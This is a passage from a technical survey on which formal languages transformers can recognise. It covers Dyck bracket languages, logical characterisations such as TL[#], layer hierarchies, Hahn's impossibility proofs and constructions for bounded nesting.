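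- Eᵢ = ReLU(−Bᵢ/i), an error signal that is positive only where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, from the feed-forward network of layer one
- tᵢ, the average of E₁ to Eᵢ, from the attention step of layer two

A string of length n is in Dyck-1 exactly when Bₙ/n and tₙ are both zero. On `())()(` the running averages are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, −1/5 and 0. The error signals are therefore 1/3 at position 3, 1/5 at position 5 and 0 elsewhere, and t₆ is (1/3 + 1/5)/6, which is 4/45. The final pair is (0, 4/45), so the string fails only the prefix condition.

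This network divides by the length twice because it never turns a violation into a mark of 1. For the string of 1,000 brackets above, E₉₉₉ is 1/999 and t₁₀₀₀ is 1/999,000, about a millionth. In the network with marks of 0 and 1, the corresponding average before rounding is 1/1,001. The smallest nonzero signal shrinks like 1/n² in the Cookbook's version and like 1/n in the other.

The construction still needs a test for whether the two numbers are zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a uniform version, which uses the same parameters for all lengths and leaves the test outside the network, and a non-uniform version, which adds a layer that does the test with cut-offs of 1/n and 1/n² but requires a maximum length fixed in advance. Neither meets the strict definition of recognition, which requires a single network to accept or reject inputs of every length by itself. Either the rounding rule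 or exact layer normalisation lets a single network do the test at every length.

Wang, Wang and Kang (2026) formally verified the uniform version in *An Algebra of Transformers*. They treat a transformer as a process built from 20 kinds of basic action, such as "uniform average" and "add", and one kind of condition. Actions can run in sequence or in parallel. For example, layer one's attention step is an identity action in parallel with a uniform average, followed by an addition. The embedding, attention and feed-forward steps form a chain of equations from the input action to the output action.

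Wang and colleagues begin the verification by proving that the arithmetic is correct. The error signals are never negative, so their average is zero only if all of them are zero, which is the prefix condition. They then use the axioms of their algebra to hide the internal actions and remove the eight silent steps that remain between input and output. The result is an equation for a process that receives a string, emits the pair (Bₙ/n, tₙ) and waits for the next string.

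The first part contains the main mathematical argument and is only a few lines long. The second part confirms that the components fit together in the right order, which would be more valuable for a network with many interacting parts. The proof covers nonempty strings and exact numbers, and it explicitly leaves the test for zero outside the network, so it does not address the shrinking gap.

### The equivalence theorem

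The compiled recogniser is one case of a general result. Yang and colleagues proved that a TL[#] formula of depth k defines a language exactly when some transformer with k layers recognises it, for transformers with fixed precision outside attention. The theorem assumes the following:

- Attention is softmax attention with a causal mask.
- A start symbol precedes every string.
- There is no position encoding, so information about order comes only from the mask.
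- Every number has a fixed number of bits, and rounding goes down. Inside attention, the network rounds each term of the two sums (the weighted values and the weights) and the final quotient, but not the sums themselves. If all the weights round to zero, attention returns the plain average.
- The feed-forward part can be any function from rounded vectors to rounded vectors, which includes ordinary ReLU networks.

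Yang and Chiang had shown that transformers with exact numbers can simulate every TL[#] formula, and that TL[#] can simulate every transformer with fixed precision throughout. Because these are different classes of transformer, the two results did not establish an equivalence. The intermediate rounding rule gives a single class for which both directions hold.

The proof that turns a formula into a transformer follows the Dyck-1 example. The embedding handles formulas of depth 0, since these only test the current symbol. Each further level of counting takes one layer, in which attention averages and the feed-forward network compares and combines.

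To turn a transformer into a formula, the proof describes the network's numbers bit by bit. For each bit of each coordinate in each layer, it constructs a formula that is true at position i exactly when that bit is 1 there.

1. Before layer one, each bit depends only on the current symbol. The formula is a list of the symbols whose embedding has a 1 in that place.
2. The feed-forward network, and the maps that produce queries, keys and values, take finitely many bits to finitely many bits. A truth table describes any such function, so "and", "or" and "not" are enough, and the formula depth does not grow.
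3. Attention is harder because a weight depends on two positions, i and j, while a formula describes only one. But a rounded query vector has finitely many possible values. The proof treats each possible query as a separate case. Once the query is fixed, every term in the sum depends on j alone.
4. To add up the terms, the formula counts, for each binary place, the positions where that bit is 1, and multiplies the count by the value of the place. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, in binary 11, 01 and 10, there are two 1s in the units place and two in the twos place, so the sum is 2·1 + 2·2 = 6. This is the only step that uses the counting operator.
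5. Attention divides one sum by another. The formula finds the bits of the quotient by long division, which requires only comparisons between multiples of the two sums.

Each layer therefore adds exactly one level of counting. The proof needs limited precision in step 3 because with exact real numbers there could be infinitely many queries, and no finite formula could list them. Even with limited precision, the translation is not a practical way to read a trained network. The proof gives each possible query vector its own case, and a vector of 64 numbers with 16 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values.

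### Why one layer is too few

In this class of transformers, two layers are necessary and sufficient to recognise Dyck-1. The compiled network does it with two. One layer is not enough, because a one-layer recogniser would translate into a formula of depth 1, and no such formula defines Dyck-1.

The network has the same obstacle, because a single layer cannot detect the order of the symbols before the last one. The query at the last position depends only on the last symbol, and the earlier symbols carry no information about their positions. If we rearrange them, attention averages the same values with the same weights. The strings `()()` and `)(()` have the same totals and the same last symbol, so the network must give them the same output. This holds even if the network computes with exact real numbers. In a two-layer network, the first layer computes a summary of the prefix at each position,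 and these summaries change when the order changes.

This argument does not work if the transformer has a position encoding. For that case, *The Transformer Cookbook* cites a proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2024) that a one-layer transformer cannot recognise Dyck languages unless its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the string. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to compute something together.

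### Each extra layer adds something

Two-layer transformers in this class can recognise Dyck-1, but one-layer transformers cannot. Yang and colleagues use their block languages to show that each additional layer allows transformers in this class to recognise more languages. Let Lₖ be the language of strings with exactly k alternating blocks. Their result about formula depth, combined with the equivalence theorem, implies that a transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise Lₖ₊₁, but no transformer in this class with k layers can.

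A transformer can recognise Lₖ with k layers because two pattern tests decide whether a string belongs to it. A string belongs to L₄, for example, exactly when it contains *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* in that order, with anything in between, and does not contain *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* in that order. Each test needs one level of counting for every symbol in its pattern, and the two tests can run in parallel.

That fewer layers fail follows from the proof about formula depth, which removes one level of counting at a time. Each step needs a rectangular region, in the plot with *a*'s across and *b*'s up, that no innermost comparison's line crosses. In an example from the paper, a formula contains the comparisons

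2·#[Q_a] ≤ 3·#[Q_b] and #[Q_a] + #[Q_b] ≤ 10

and we consider strings with nine *a*'s and eight *b*'s that begin with *baaaaa* and end with *bbababb*. Two *a*'s and two *b*'s remain for the middle. Whatever their order, the running totals there stay between 5 and 7 for *a* and between 1 and 3 for *b*. Twice the first total is at least 10 and three times the second is at most 9, so the first comparison is false throughout the middle. The sum is at most 10, so the second comparison is true throughout.

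The cropping lemma guarantees that such a region exists if the string is long enough. Within a horizontal strip of the height we want, above any horizontal lines, a sloping line spans only a limited width. If the strip is at least three times that wide, the line misses either the left or the right third of the strip, and we keep that third. Repeating this for each of c lines leaves a region of the basic width if the strip starts out 3ᶜ times as wide.

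The reduction lemma then removes a level of counting, and each reduction uses up one block. Because the region lies along the top edge of the previous one, the path out of it goes only to the right, and the extra *a*'s join the final block. Only the path into the region adds a new block. After k − 1 reductions, the fixed beginning has k blocks, and order inside the last region still decides membership in Lₖ₊₁, which the remaining formula of depth 1 cannot detect. (This describes even k; for odd k, *a* and *b* change places.)

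The causal mask limits how many blocks each level can handle, because formulas can count only the positions to the left. If they could also count the positions to the right, each level could handle one block at each end. Yang and colleagues show that k levels are then enough for 2k − 1 blocks, and that k − 1 levels are not.

Earlier work had already separated transformers by their number of layers, but under different conditions. Two results for softmax attention, by Sanford and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2025), allow the parameters to depend on input length, and the first also assumes an unproven conjecture. Yang and colleagues' hierarchy requires one set of parameters to work at every length, and its proof is unconditional. Yang and colleagues also prove a hierarchy for transformers with three common position encodings (sinusoidal, RoPE and ALiBi), using a different family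 of languages.

### Training networks on the block languages

Yang and colleagues also tested whether trained networks follow this hierarchy, using transformers of one to ten layers on the languages L₃ to L₁₂. The networks had a causal mask and no position encoding. The task was next-symbol prediction, which for Lₖ means deciding at every position whether the string could end there.

Prediction needs two fewer levels of counting than recognition, so k layers should be enough to predict Lₖ₊₂ but not Lₖ₊₃. For example, a string in L₃ can end at any position where the current symbol is an *a* and a *b* has already occurred, which a formula of depth 1 can express.

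For each language, the networks trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols, and the tests included strings of up to 400 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the prediction was right at every position.

| Language | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with that many layers | Accuracy with one layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₃ | 1 | 100% | – |
| L₄ | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| L₅ | 3 | 100% | 51% |
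| L₆ | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| L₇ | 5 | 100% | 49% |
| L₈ | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| L₉ | 7 | 95% | 66% |
| L₁₀ | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| L₁₁ | 9 | 96% | 31% |
| L₁₂ | 10 | 62% | 27% |

With one layer, accuracy falls from 100% on L₃ to 22% on L₄, matching the theoretical limit. For each language up to L₇, the smallest network that can theoretically solve the task reaches 100% accuracy.

Scores such as 77% on L₁₀ with seven layers do not contradict the theorem, which only rules out a network that is right on every string of every length. A network can fall short of that and still handle most strings of a few hundred symbols. The 62% on L₁₂ is a training failure, since suitable parameters for ten layers exist but training did not find them. Adding layers did not always help either, as accuracy on L₁₁ fell from 96% with nine layers to 89% with ten.

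Yang and colleagues trained transformers without position encodings, which most language models have, because they expect that with them the theoretical limits would show up only on extremely long inputs. The match between theory and training is therefore evidence only about causal transformers without position encodings, on one family of languages. The tasks did not include Dyck-1, so separate experiments are needed to test whether training finds the two-layer bracket recogniser.

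## Attention that selects one position, and the early impossibility proofs

The two-layer recogniser seems to contradict one of the first theorems about transformers. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) concluded that self-attention cannot model hierarchical structure unless the number of layers or heads grows with the length of the input. His proof for unique hard attention rules out recognising Dyck-1. His separate proof for softmax attention limits how confident a network can be in its answers, not whether they are correct.

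### Fixing a few symbols so that most of the others have no effect

In the first proof, Hahn assumes that each attention head at each position copies the vector from the position with the highest score, with ties going to the leftmost. He also assumes that the number of layers and heads is fixed, and that each score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved. The vectors can hold any information, the position encodings can be arbitrary, and the feed-forward part can compute any function.

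He proves that we can fix a small share of the input symbols, as small as we like, so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining symbols. The number c does not grow with the length of the string. For the first layer and an alphabet of 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take one head at position i, and suppose we know the symbol there. Every position j has a highest score that it could reach, which it reaches when it holds its most favourable symbol. Rank the positions by this score.
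2. If one of the top k positions holds its most favourable symbol, no position further down can beat it. The head then always reads one of those k positions.
3. So we want to fix a few symbols in such a way that every ranking has a favourable symbol somewhere in its top k. Fix each symbol with a small probability q, and choose 0 or 1 at random. All of the top k positions miss with probability (1 − q/2)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows.
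4. This is not yet enough, because the number of rankings grows with the length of the string. With q = 0.1 and k = 200, the probability of a miss is about 0.000035, but a million rankings would still produce about 35 misses on average. Hahn therefore uses the Lovász local lemma. It guarantees that some choice avoids every miss, however many rankings there are, if each miss is unlikely enough and depends on only a few others. To meet that condition, he first fixes the symbols that appear near the top of too many rankings.
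5. Each first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of symbols. The proof treats these vectors as the new input and repeats the argument for the next layer.

Each round fixes some more symbols and increases how many symbols a vector can depend on. With a fixed number of layers, both counts stay within limits that we can choose or calculate in advance.

To apply this to Dyck-1, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing ones. In a string of 1,000 brackets, that leaves 600 in the middle. Suppose the theorem fixes 100 of those and the output depends on 300 of the 500 that remain free. We can choose the free brackets so that the whole string is balanced, since the 200 opening brackets at the start make it easy to keep the count from falling below zero. If we then flip one of the 200 free brackets that have no effect on the output, the numbers of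 opening and closing brackets no longer match but the output stays the same, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings. For a real network c may be far larger than 300, and the argument then needs a longer string.

This works because no small set of brackets in the middle determines whether the string is in Dyck-1. In other languages, a few symbols can be enough. Hahn's example is aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. With suitable position encodings, a head can search for a *b* in the first half or an *a* in the second, and the network rejects the string if the head finds one. If we replace the letters with brackets, the strings in aⁿbⁿ become `()`, `(())`, `((()))` and so on, which can nest to any depth. Similarly, *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* describes a two-layer network for palindromes, in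 which each position reads the symbol at its mirror position and the second layer searches for a mismatch.

Hard attention can therefore handle unlimited nesting in these languages, because a symbol's position determines where its partner is. In Dyck-1, however, finding the partner requires counting the brackets in between, and a head that copies a single vector cannot count them.

The premise in step 2 fails for averaging because a uniform attention head gives every visible position the same weight, whatever symbols are there. No fixed symbol can therefore stop the head from attending to the others. The first layer of the Dyck-1 recogniser depends on every bracket in the prefix, and Hahn's first theorem does not apply to it.

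### With a causal mask: exactly the star-free languages

Hahn's theorem places limits on what hard attention can do. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) determined exactly which languages one version of hard attention can recognise. Their networks have no position encoding and use a strict causal mask, under which each position attends to earlier positions but not to itself.

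A star-free language is one that we can build from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using only union, concatenation and complement. The empty string and the strings `()`, `()()`, `()()()` and so on form such a language. Although the natural description is "repeat `()`", we can describe them without repetition as the strings that do not start with `)`, do not end with `(`, and contain neither `((` nor `))`. The set of *a*-strings of even length is regular but not star-free.

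The proof depends on these networks having only finitely many possible vectors. Each position starts with a vector determined by its symbol, and the alphabet is finite. A head copies a vector from one position, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current position's vector, so the set of possible vectors is still finite after a fixed number of layers. If ties go to the rightmost position, rules such as "find the most recent position with property S, and check whether it has property V" describe what a head does.

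Linear temporal logic can express this with its "since" operator. The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. The head's rule becomes "(not S) since (S and V)". Conversely, a head can evaluate "φ since ψ" by finding the most recent position where ψ is true or φ is false, and checking ψ there. Logicians had long known that this logic defines exactly the star-free languages.

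Dyck-1 is not star-free, because every star-free language is regular and Dyck-1 is not. Suppose a machine with m states recognised Dyck-1. Among the strings of 1 to m + 1 opening brackets, two different strings, with p and q brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If we add p closing brackets to each, the first string is balanced and the second is not, but the machine either accepts both or rejects both. This argument relies on unlimited nesting, so it does not apply to the languages Dyck-(k,D), which limit nesting to depth D and are star-free.

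The strict mask, which stops a position from attending to itself, also matters. Most transformers allow self-attention of this kind. Without position encodings, a hard-attention network that allows it gives the same answer when a symbol is repeated next to itself, so it cannot tell `()` from `(()`.

Hard attention and TL[#] can each recognise languages that the other cannot. "Contains `((`" is star-free, so strictly masked hard attention can recognise it, but no TL[#] formula defines it. Dyck-1 is definable in TL[#], but hard attention cannot recognise it. Neither can handle PARITY. A softmax head can spread its weight or concentrate it, so each idealisation leaves out part of what real heads do.

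There is some evidence that trained heads do concentrate their attention on one position. Yang, Chiang and Angluin point to an experiment on Dyck languages in which the second layer learned to do this with almost all its weight. But transformers with hard attention also cannot recognise MAJORITY, the set of binary strings with more 1s than 0s, and Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learn this task and generalise to longer strings. Hard attention is therefore too weak to model how trained networks do the kind of counting that Dyck-1 requires.

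### With position encodings: a circuit bound

With position encodings, hard attention can recognise some non-regular languages, such as aⁿbⁿ and the palindromes, so the fact that Dyck-1 is not regular no longer rules it out. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* closes this gap by proving that every language unique hard attention recognises is in AC0. The bound holds without a mask and for arbitrary position encodings. AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Unlike TC0 circuits, these circuits have no threshold gates.

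The proof turns a network into a circuit for each input length n:

1. Replace each vector with a record of everything that went into it. At the start, this is the symbol, its position and the length n, which takes a number of bits proportional to log n. With H heads, each layer makes the record H + 1 times as long, so it remains proportional to log n.
2. A truth table for c·log₂ n bits has only nᶜ rows, so a circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can compute any function of a few such records. This takes care of the scores and of comparisons between them.
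3. An AND gate for each position checks whether it has won all its comparisons. A few more gates break ties and copy the winner's record.

Each layer of the network adds a fixed number of levels to the circuit. If attention averages over positions instead of selecting one, the first step of the argument fails, because the average can be taken over any subset of the positions and there are exponentially many subsets.

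It remains to show that Dyck-1 is outside AC0. In 1984 Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that AC0 circuits cannot decide whether a string has equally many 0s and 1s, or equivalently, equally many opening and closing brackets. Suppose we put n opening brackets before a string of n brackets and n closing brackets after it, so that `))((` becomes `(((())(())))`. The added opening brackets keep the running count of opening minus closing brackets from dropping below zero within the original string, so the longer string is in Dyck-1 exactly when the original has equally many of each. An AC0 circuit for Dyck-1 would therefore yield one for the equal-count problem, contradicting the 1984 result.

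Hahn's theorem had already shown that transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise Dyck-1. The circuit bound also rules out every other language known to lie outside AC0, with no new argument about attention. The bound is not exact, because Barceló and colleagues proved that these transformers cannot recognise some AC0 languages either, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

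### Softmax attention: one symbol has little influence

For softmax attention, Hahn's proof starts from the observation that no single symbol can have much weight in a long string. It has three premises:

- The numbers of layers and heads, and all parameters, are the same at every length.
- The vectors stay within a fixed size, so every attention score lies between −A and A for some fixed A.
- Every function that the network applies at a single position has a maximum slope. (The technical term is Lipschitz-continuous.)

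Under the second premise, a position has the most weight when its own score is A and all the others are −A. Its weight is then

eᴬ / (eᴬ + (n − 1)e⁻ᴬ)

which is at most e²ᴬ/(n − 1). For A = 1 and n = 1,001, this is about 0.007.

Changing one symbol before the last position may greatly change the vector at that symbol's position, but attention passes only a share of the difference, of order 1/n, to each other position. In the next layer, each other position again receives such a share, plus a weighted average of changes that are themselves of order 1/n. The attention weights also shift, by a total of order 1/n. By the third premise, the feed-forward part can enlarge the changes only by a constant factor. After a fixed number of layers, the vector at the last position has therefore changed by at most a constant divided by n.

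Hahn applies this lemma to next-symbol prediction for Dyck-2. The prefixes `(()()()` and `[()()()`, each extended by many more copies of `()`, differ only in their first symbol. If the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be `)` after the first prefix and `]` after the second. But the longer the prefixes get, the closer the network's predictions for them must be, so in the limit it can do no better than chance at choosing between the two closing brackets.

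He measures the network's error by cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. At least a fixed share of his random test strings are prefixes that end in a closing bracket but still have an unclosed one. The average loss therefore stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount, however long the strings become. For PARITY, the loss rises to that of a predictor that ignores the context.

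Proving that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, so Hahn proved a limit on loss instead of accuracy.

His theorem covers PARITY and Dyck-2. The proof for Dyck-2 needs a choice between two closing brackets, and Dyck-1 has only one. The lemma still applies to Dyck-1. Flipping any bracket of a balanced string makes it unbalanced, so if the three premises hold, a network must give almost the same output for many pairs of strings where one is balanced and the other is not.

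### A small margin can still have the right sign

Recognition depends only on the sign of the output, and two numbers can be extremely close and still fall on different sides of a threshold. The counts for Dyck-1 are an example. The simpler construction from *The Transformer Cookbook* yields two numbers, Bₙ/n and tₙ, which are both zero exactly when the string is balanced. A feed-forward network can combine them into the single output

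−|Bₙ/n| − tₙ

which is zero for every string in Dyck-1 and negative for every other string. Suppose the network accepts when the output is zero or more, which is the convention in Strobl and colleagues' survey. It then recognises Dyck-1 at every length with one set of parameters, and it satisfies all three of Hahn's premises.

The lemma holds for this network. For 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, the output is 0, which the usual output function turns into a probability of 0.5. If we flip the second-to-last bracket, the output is −0.002 and the probability is 0.4995. The network classifies both strings correctly, but the probabilities are so close together that a small rounding error could reverse either result.

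The recogniser with rounding does better because it outputs +1 or −1 at every length. The lemma does not apply to it because rounding down violates the third premise, as does exact layer normalisation.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, first made this case in full, for PARITY. Their two-layer network computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s. Each position i compares this with i/n, which its position encoding supplies, and only position k receives a nonzero mark. One head in layer two gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between them reveals whether k is odd. For even n the output is

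(−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · 2 tanh(c)/n²

where c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.0000015 away from zero, but always on the correct side. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the network made no mistakes, while its cross-entropy approached 1 bit, the same as for random guessing.

The transformer in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) also classifies strings by the sign of its output. It handles strings without any 1s separately by computing 1/(2n) − k/n, where k is the number of 1s. This is positive if k is zero and negative otherwise. The same method works for the balance condition, since 1/(2n) − |Bₙ|/n is positive exactly when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

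Chiang and Cholak then showed how to make the cross-entropy of any recogniser with exact layer normalisation as low as we like at every length. They add a layer that sets every entry of the final vector to zero except the output s and its negative. Normalisation rescales these two entries to a fixed size and preserves their signs, however small s was. Hahn's lemma applies again if a small constant is added to the variance, as implementations do.

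We can also avoid the impossibility result by dropping its second premise, that attention scores are bounded. Multiplying all scores by log n makes them unbounded. Chiang and Cholak's example is FIRST, the set of bit strings that begin with a 1. Suppose a head gives the first symbol a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. At n = 1,000, the first symbol's weight is 0.003 without scaling and just over 0.5 with it. With scaling, the weight stays above one half at every length. Scaling has no effect on heads that count brackets, however, because their scores are all zero.

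### What readers took from the proofs

In his summary, Hahn made the sweeping claim that transformers cannot model basic recursion with either kind of attention, but he qualified it in his discussion. He pointed out that the results concern sufficiently long strings, that for any maximum length some transformer gives perfect answers, and that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations" of language systems. He also suggested that transformers may do well on natural language because people use recursion only in restricted ways.

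Later papers often gave only a short version of Hahn's result. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, wrote that Hahn had shown that transformers cannot recognise PARITY and Dyck-2, but added that this applied to very long strings and did not concern learning. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) gave the same summary without any conditions. For softmax attention, "cannot recognise" misdescribes the theorem, which is about loss.

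Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave the counterexample for Dyck-1, and *The Transformer Cookbook* based its own construction on it. The counterexample extends to Shuffle-Dyck-k by using a separate average for each bracket type. They noted that r bits of precision are enough for lengths exponential in r, so the shrinking margin is manageable in practice if the network computes precisely enough.

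From their results on PARITY and FIRST, Chiang and Cholak concluded that we should ask separately whether a transformer can recognise a language, whether it can do so with low cross-entropy, and whether training will produce one that does. A transformer can recognise PARITY, and with exact layer normalisation it can do so with low cross-entropy, but training failed in every setting they tried. They also argued that low cross-entropy is a poor measure of what an architecture can express, since it can depend on a small detail such as the constant in layer normalisation.

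The weak influence of single symbols still has practical consequences. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to recognise FIRST on strings of length 10, accuracy at length 1,000 was hardly better than chance. The networks had learned to give the first symbol enough weight for short strings, but in longer ones the other symbols outweighed it. With attention scores scaled by log n, the networks reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000 for every training length tested. The change also helped an English-to-Vietnamese translation system trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens. On longer sentences, its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 11.4 to 12.4.

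## Brackets with a limit on nesting

Hahn's proof that hard attention cannot recognise Dyck-1 needs strings that nest more deeply as they get longer. Dyck-(k,D) excludes such strings by allowing at most D open brackets at once, however long the string is. With this limit, a finite-state machine can check the brackets, and so can some transformers that fail when nesting is unlimited.

For one bracket type and D = 2, the machine has one state for each permitted nesting depth (0, 1 and 2), plus a failure state that it never leaves. It starts in state 0 and accepts if it ends there.

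| State | Next state after `(` | Next state after `)` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | fail |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | fail | 1 |
| fail | fail | fail |

The machine passes through states 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on `(())()` and accepts the string. It fails at the third bracket of `((()))`, although that string is balanced. With more bracket types, each state is a list of the open brackets, and the machine also fails if a closing bracket is of the wrong type.

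These languages are star-free as well as regular. A regular language is star-free if no string, read repeatedly, takes its smallest machine round a cycle of two or more states. PARITY is not star-free, because each 1 switches its machine between two states. In the bracket machine, repeating a string with more opening than closing brackets raises the nesting depth until it exceeds the limit, and repeating one with more closing brackets lowers the depth until it falls below zero. A string with equal numbers of each can only replace some open brackets with the same number of others. A second reading then fails unless the new brackets have the same types as the old ones, in which case the state has not changed.

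### The case for a limit

The sentence "The report that the committee that the minister chose wrote vanished" introduces three subjects before giving their verbs in reverse order, like closing brackets. Linguists call this centre-embedding. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) cite research showing that it rarely goes deeper than three levels. They accept that conversation and narrative can nest more deeply, but argue that the limit is fairly small there too. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) attribute the limit to human memory. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give an example from computer formats: matching curly braces to a fixed depth in JSON,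 a common data format.

The limited nesting in sentences that people produce is a good reason to study Dyck-(k,D), but linguists disagree about whether the grammar of a language itself has a limit. How the size of a network grows with D also matters, because a construction that needs only a small network for three levels may need a much larger one for thirty.

### Cancelling pairs layer by layer

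Yao and colleagues give a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognises Dyck-(k,D). It cancels the innermost pairs first, then the pairs around them, and so on.

Each position stores its bracket's type and direction, its position as the fraction i/n, a match mark and an error mark. Both marks start at 0. Each of the first D layers then does the following:

1. One head finds the closest unmatched bracket to the left. It gives position j the score j/n − mⱼ, where mⱼ is the match mark. Unmatched brackets score above zero and matched ones below it, and among the unmatched ones the closest has the highest score. Another head does the same to the right.
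2. Each opening bracket compares itself with the bracket found on its right, and each closing bracket with the one found on its left.
3. If the two brackets face each other and have the same type, the network marks them as matched. If they face each other but have different types, it sets the error mark. If they face the same way, nothing changes until a later layer.

The last layer checks whether any position has an error mark or lacks a match mark, and the network accepts if none does. On `([)]`, layer one compares the adjacent brackets `[` and `)`, which have different types, so the network rejects.

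The D cancelling layers also enforce the limit on nesting. A pair can cancel only after everything inside it has cancelled, so each level of nesting takes one layer. With D = 2, the outermost pair of `((()))` remains after two layers, and the final check detects it.

The network needs only about log k numbers per position in each layer, enough to write the bracket type in binary. But the fractions i/n must be distinct, which takes about 20 bits for a string of a million symbols. Yao and colleagues can replace hard attention with softmax, but only by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the string.

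Yang, Chiang and Angluin express the same method in B-RASP, or Boolean RASP. This is a small programming language in which every value is true or false at each position, and its programs compile into hard-attention transformers. On `((()))`, their program for one bracket type and D = 2 computes these values:

| | `(` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol just before is `(` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
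| The symbol just after is `)` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Matched with a direct neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest remaining bracket to the left is `(` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Closest remaining bracket to the right is `)` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| This bracket is in order | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

"Remaining" brackets are those without a match in the third row. The program accepts only if the last row is true everywhere, so it rejects this string. On `(()())`, only the two outer brackets remain after the third row, and they face each other, so the program accepts.

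The B-RASP version has no position codes. To read the previous symbol, an attention head gives every earlier position the same score, and the tie-breaking rule selects the closest one. The mask must be strict, since otherwise the closest position would be the current one. The heads that attend to the right are convenient but not necessary, because strictly causal networks of this kind already recognise every star-free language.

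### Computing the nesting depth first

The second construction by Yao and colleagues uses the same number of layers for every D. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second layer uses these depths to find the bracket that has to close next.

As in the simpler recogniser for Dyck-1, the average in layer one is dᵢ/i, where dᵢ is the nesting depth at position i. The division by i is a nuisance, because the same depth gives a different number at every position. To remove it, the network uses 1/i as well, forms the pair

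(dᵢ/i, (D + 2 − dᵢ)/i)

and applies layer normalisation to scale the pair to a fixed length. The result depends only on the ratio of the two entries, in which i cancels. Each nesting depth therefore becomes a direction in the plane. For D = 2, depths 0, 1 and 2 correspond to angles of 0, about 18 and 45 degrees. The dot product of two such directions is 1 if the depths are equal, and smaller by at least 1/(10D²) if they are not.

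In layer two, position i gives position j the score

20D² · (direction i · direction j) + j/n + 2oⱼ

where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. Opening brackets at the same depth as position i score at least 20D² + 2, and everything else scores at most 20D² + 1. Among the opening brackets at the right depth, the term j/n favours the latest. This is the most recent unclosed bracket, because the string could not have returned to this depth from below without a later opening bracket. After `([]`, for example, the depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one. The next closing bracket must therefore be `)`.

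Two layers are enough to predict the legal next symbols in this way. A recogniser needs three in this construction because it also has to catch earlier mistakes. In layer two, each closing bracket attends to the latest opening bracket whose depth matches the depth just before the closing bracket, and the layer compares their types. On `([)]`, the round closing bracket attends to the square opening bracket, so the layer sets an error mark, which layer three detects. The recogniser also marks every position where the depth is negative or greater than D.

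The head in layer two has to concentrate on one position even though the top two scores can differ by as little as 2/n. This makes it a hard-attention head in practice, although Yao and colleagues describe the network as using softmax attention.

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a summary of it. With fixed precision, that summary has to hold the whole list of open brackets, which takes memory proportional to D log k, where D is the nesting limit and k is the number of bracket types. For 8 bracket types and D = 10, that is about 30 bits. The transformer needs only about log k numbers per position, because it can use attention to look back at the brackets instead of storing the list. However, it needs more precise numbers as the string grows, and its running time rises with the square of the string's length, while a recurrent network's rises in proportion to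 the length.

### Counting openings and closings at each depth

C-RASP can recognise bounded nesting without position codes and without selecting single positions. With one bracket type, we only need to add an upper limit to the formula for Dyck-1. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a short program for D = 4. In TL[#], the extra condition for any D is

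#[ #[*open*] > #[*close*] + D ] = 0

which requires that no prefix has more than D unclosed brackets. The formula depth is still 2 whatever D is, so two layers are enough for every limit.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin recount an argument by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal that softmax transformers with neither position codes nor a start symbol cannot handle even one bracket type with D = 2. When a string begins with opening brackets, attention averages identical vectors, so the result is the same after `(` as after `((`. The network needs to distinguish these prefixes because another opening bracket is legal only after the first. With a start symbol, it can do so because the share of opening brackets is 1/2 after one and 2/3 after two.

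With several bracket types, the program also has to check that types match. Altabaa and colleagues do this by keeping separate counts for each nesting depth and type:

1. Compute the height H, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.
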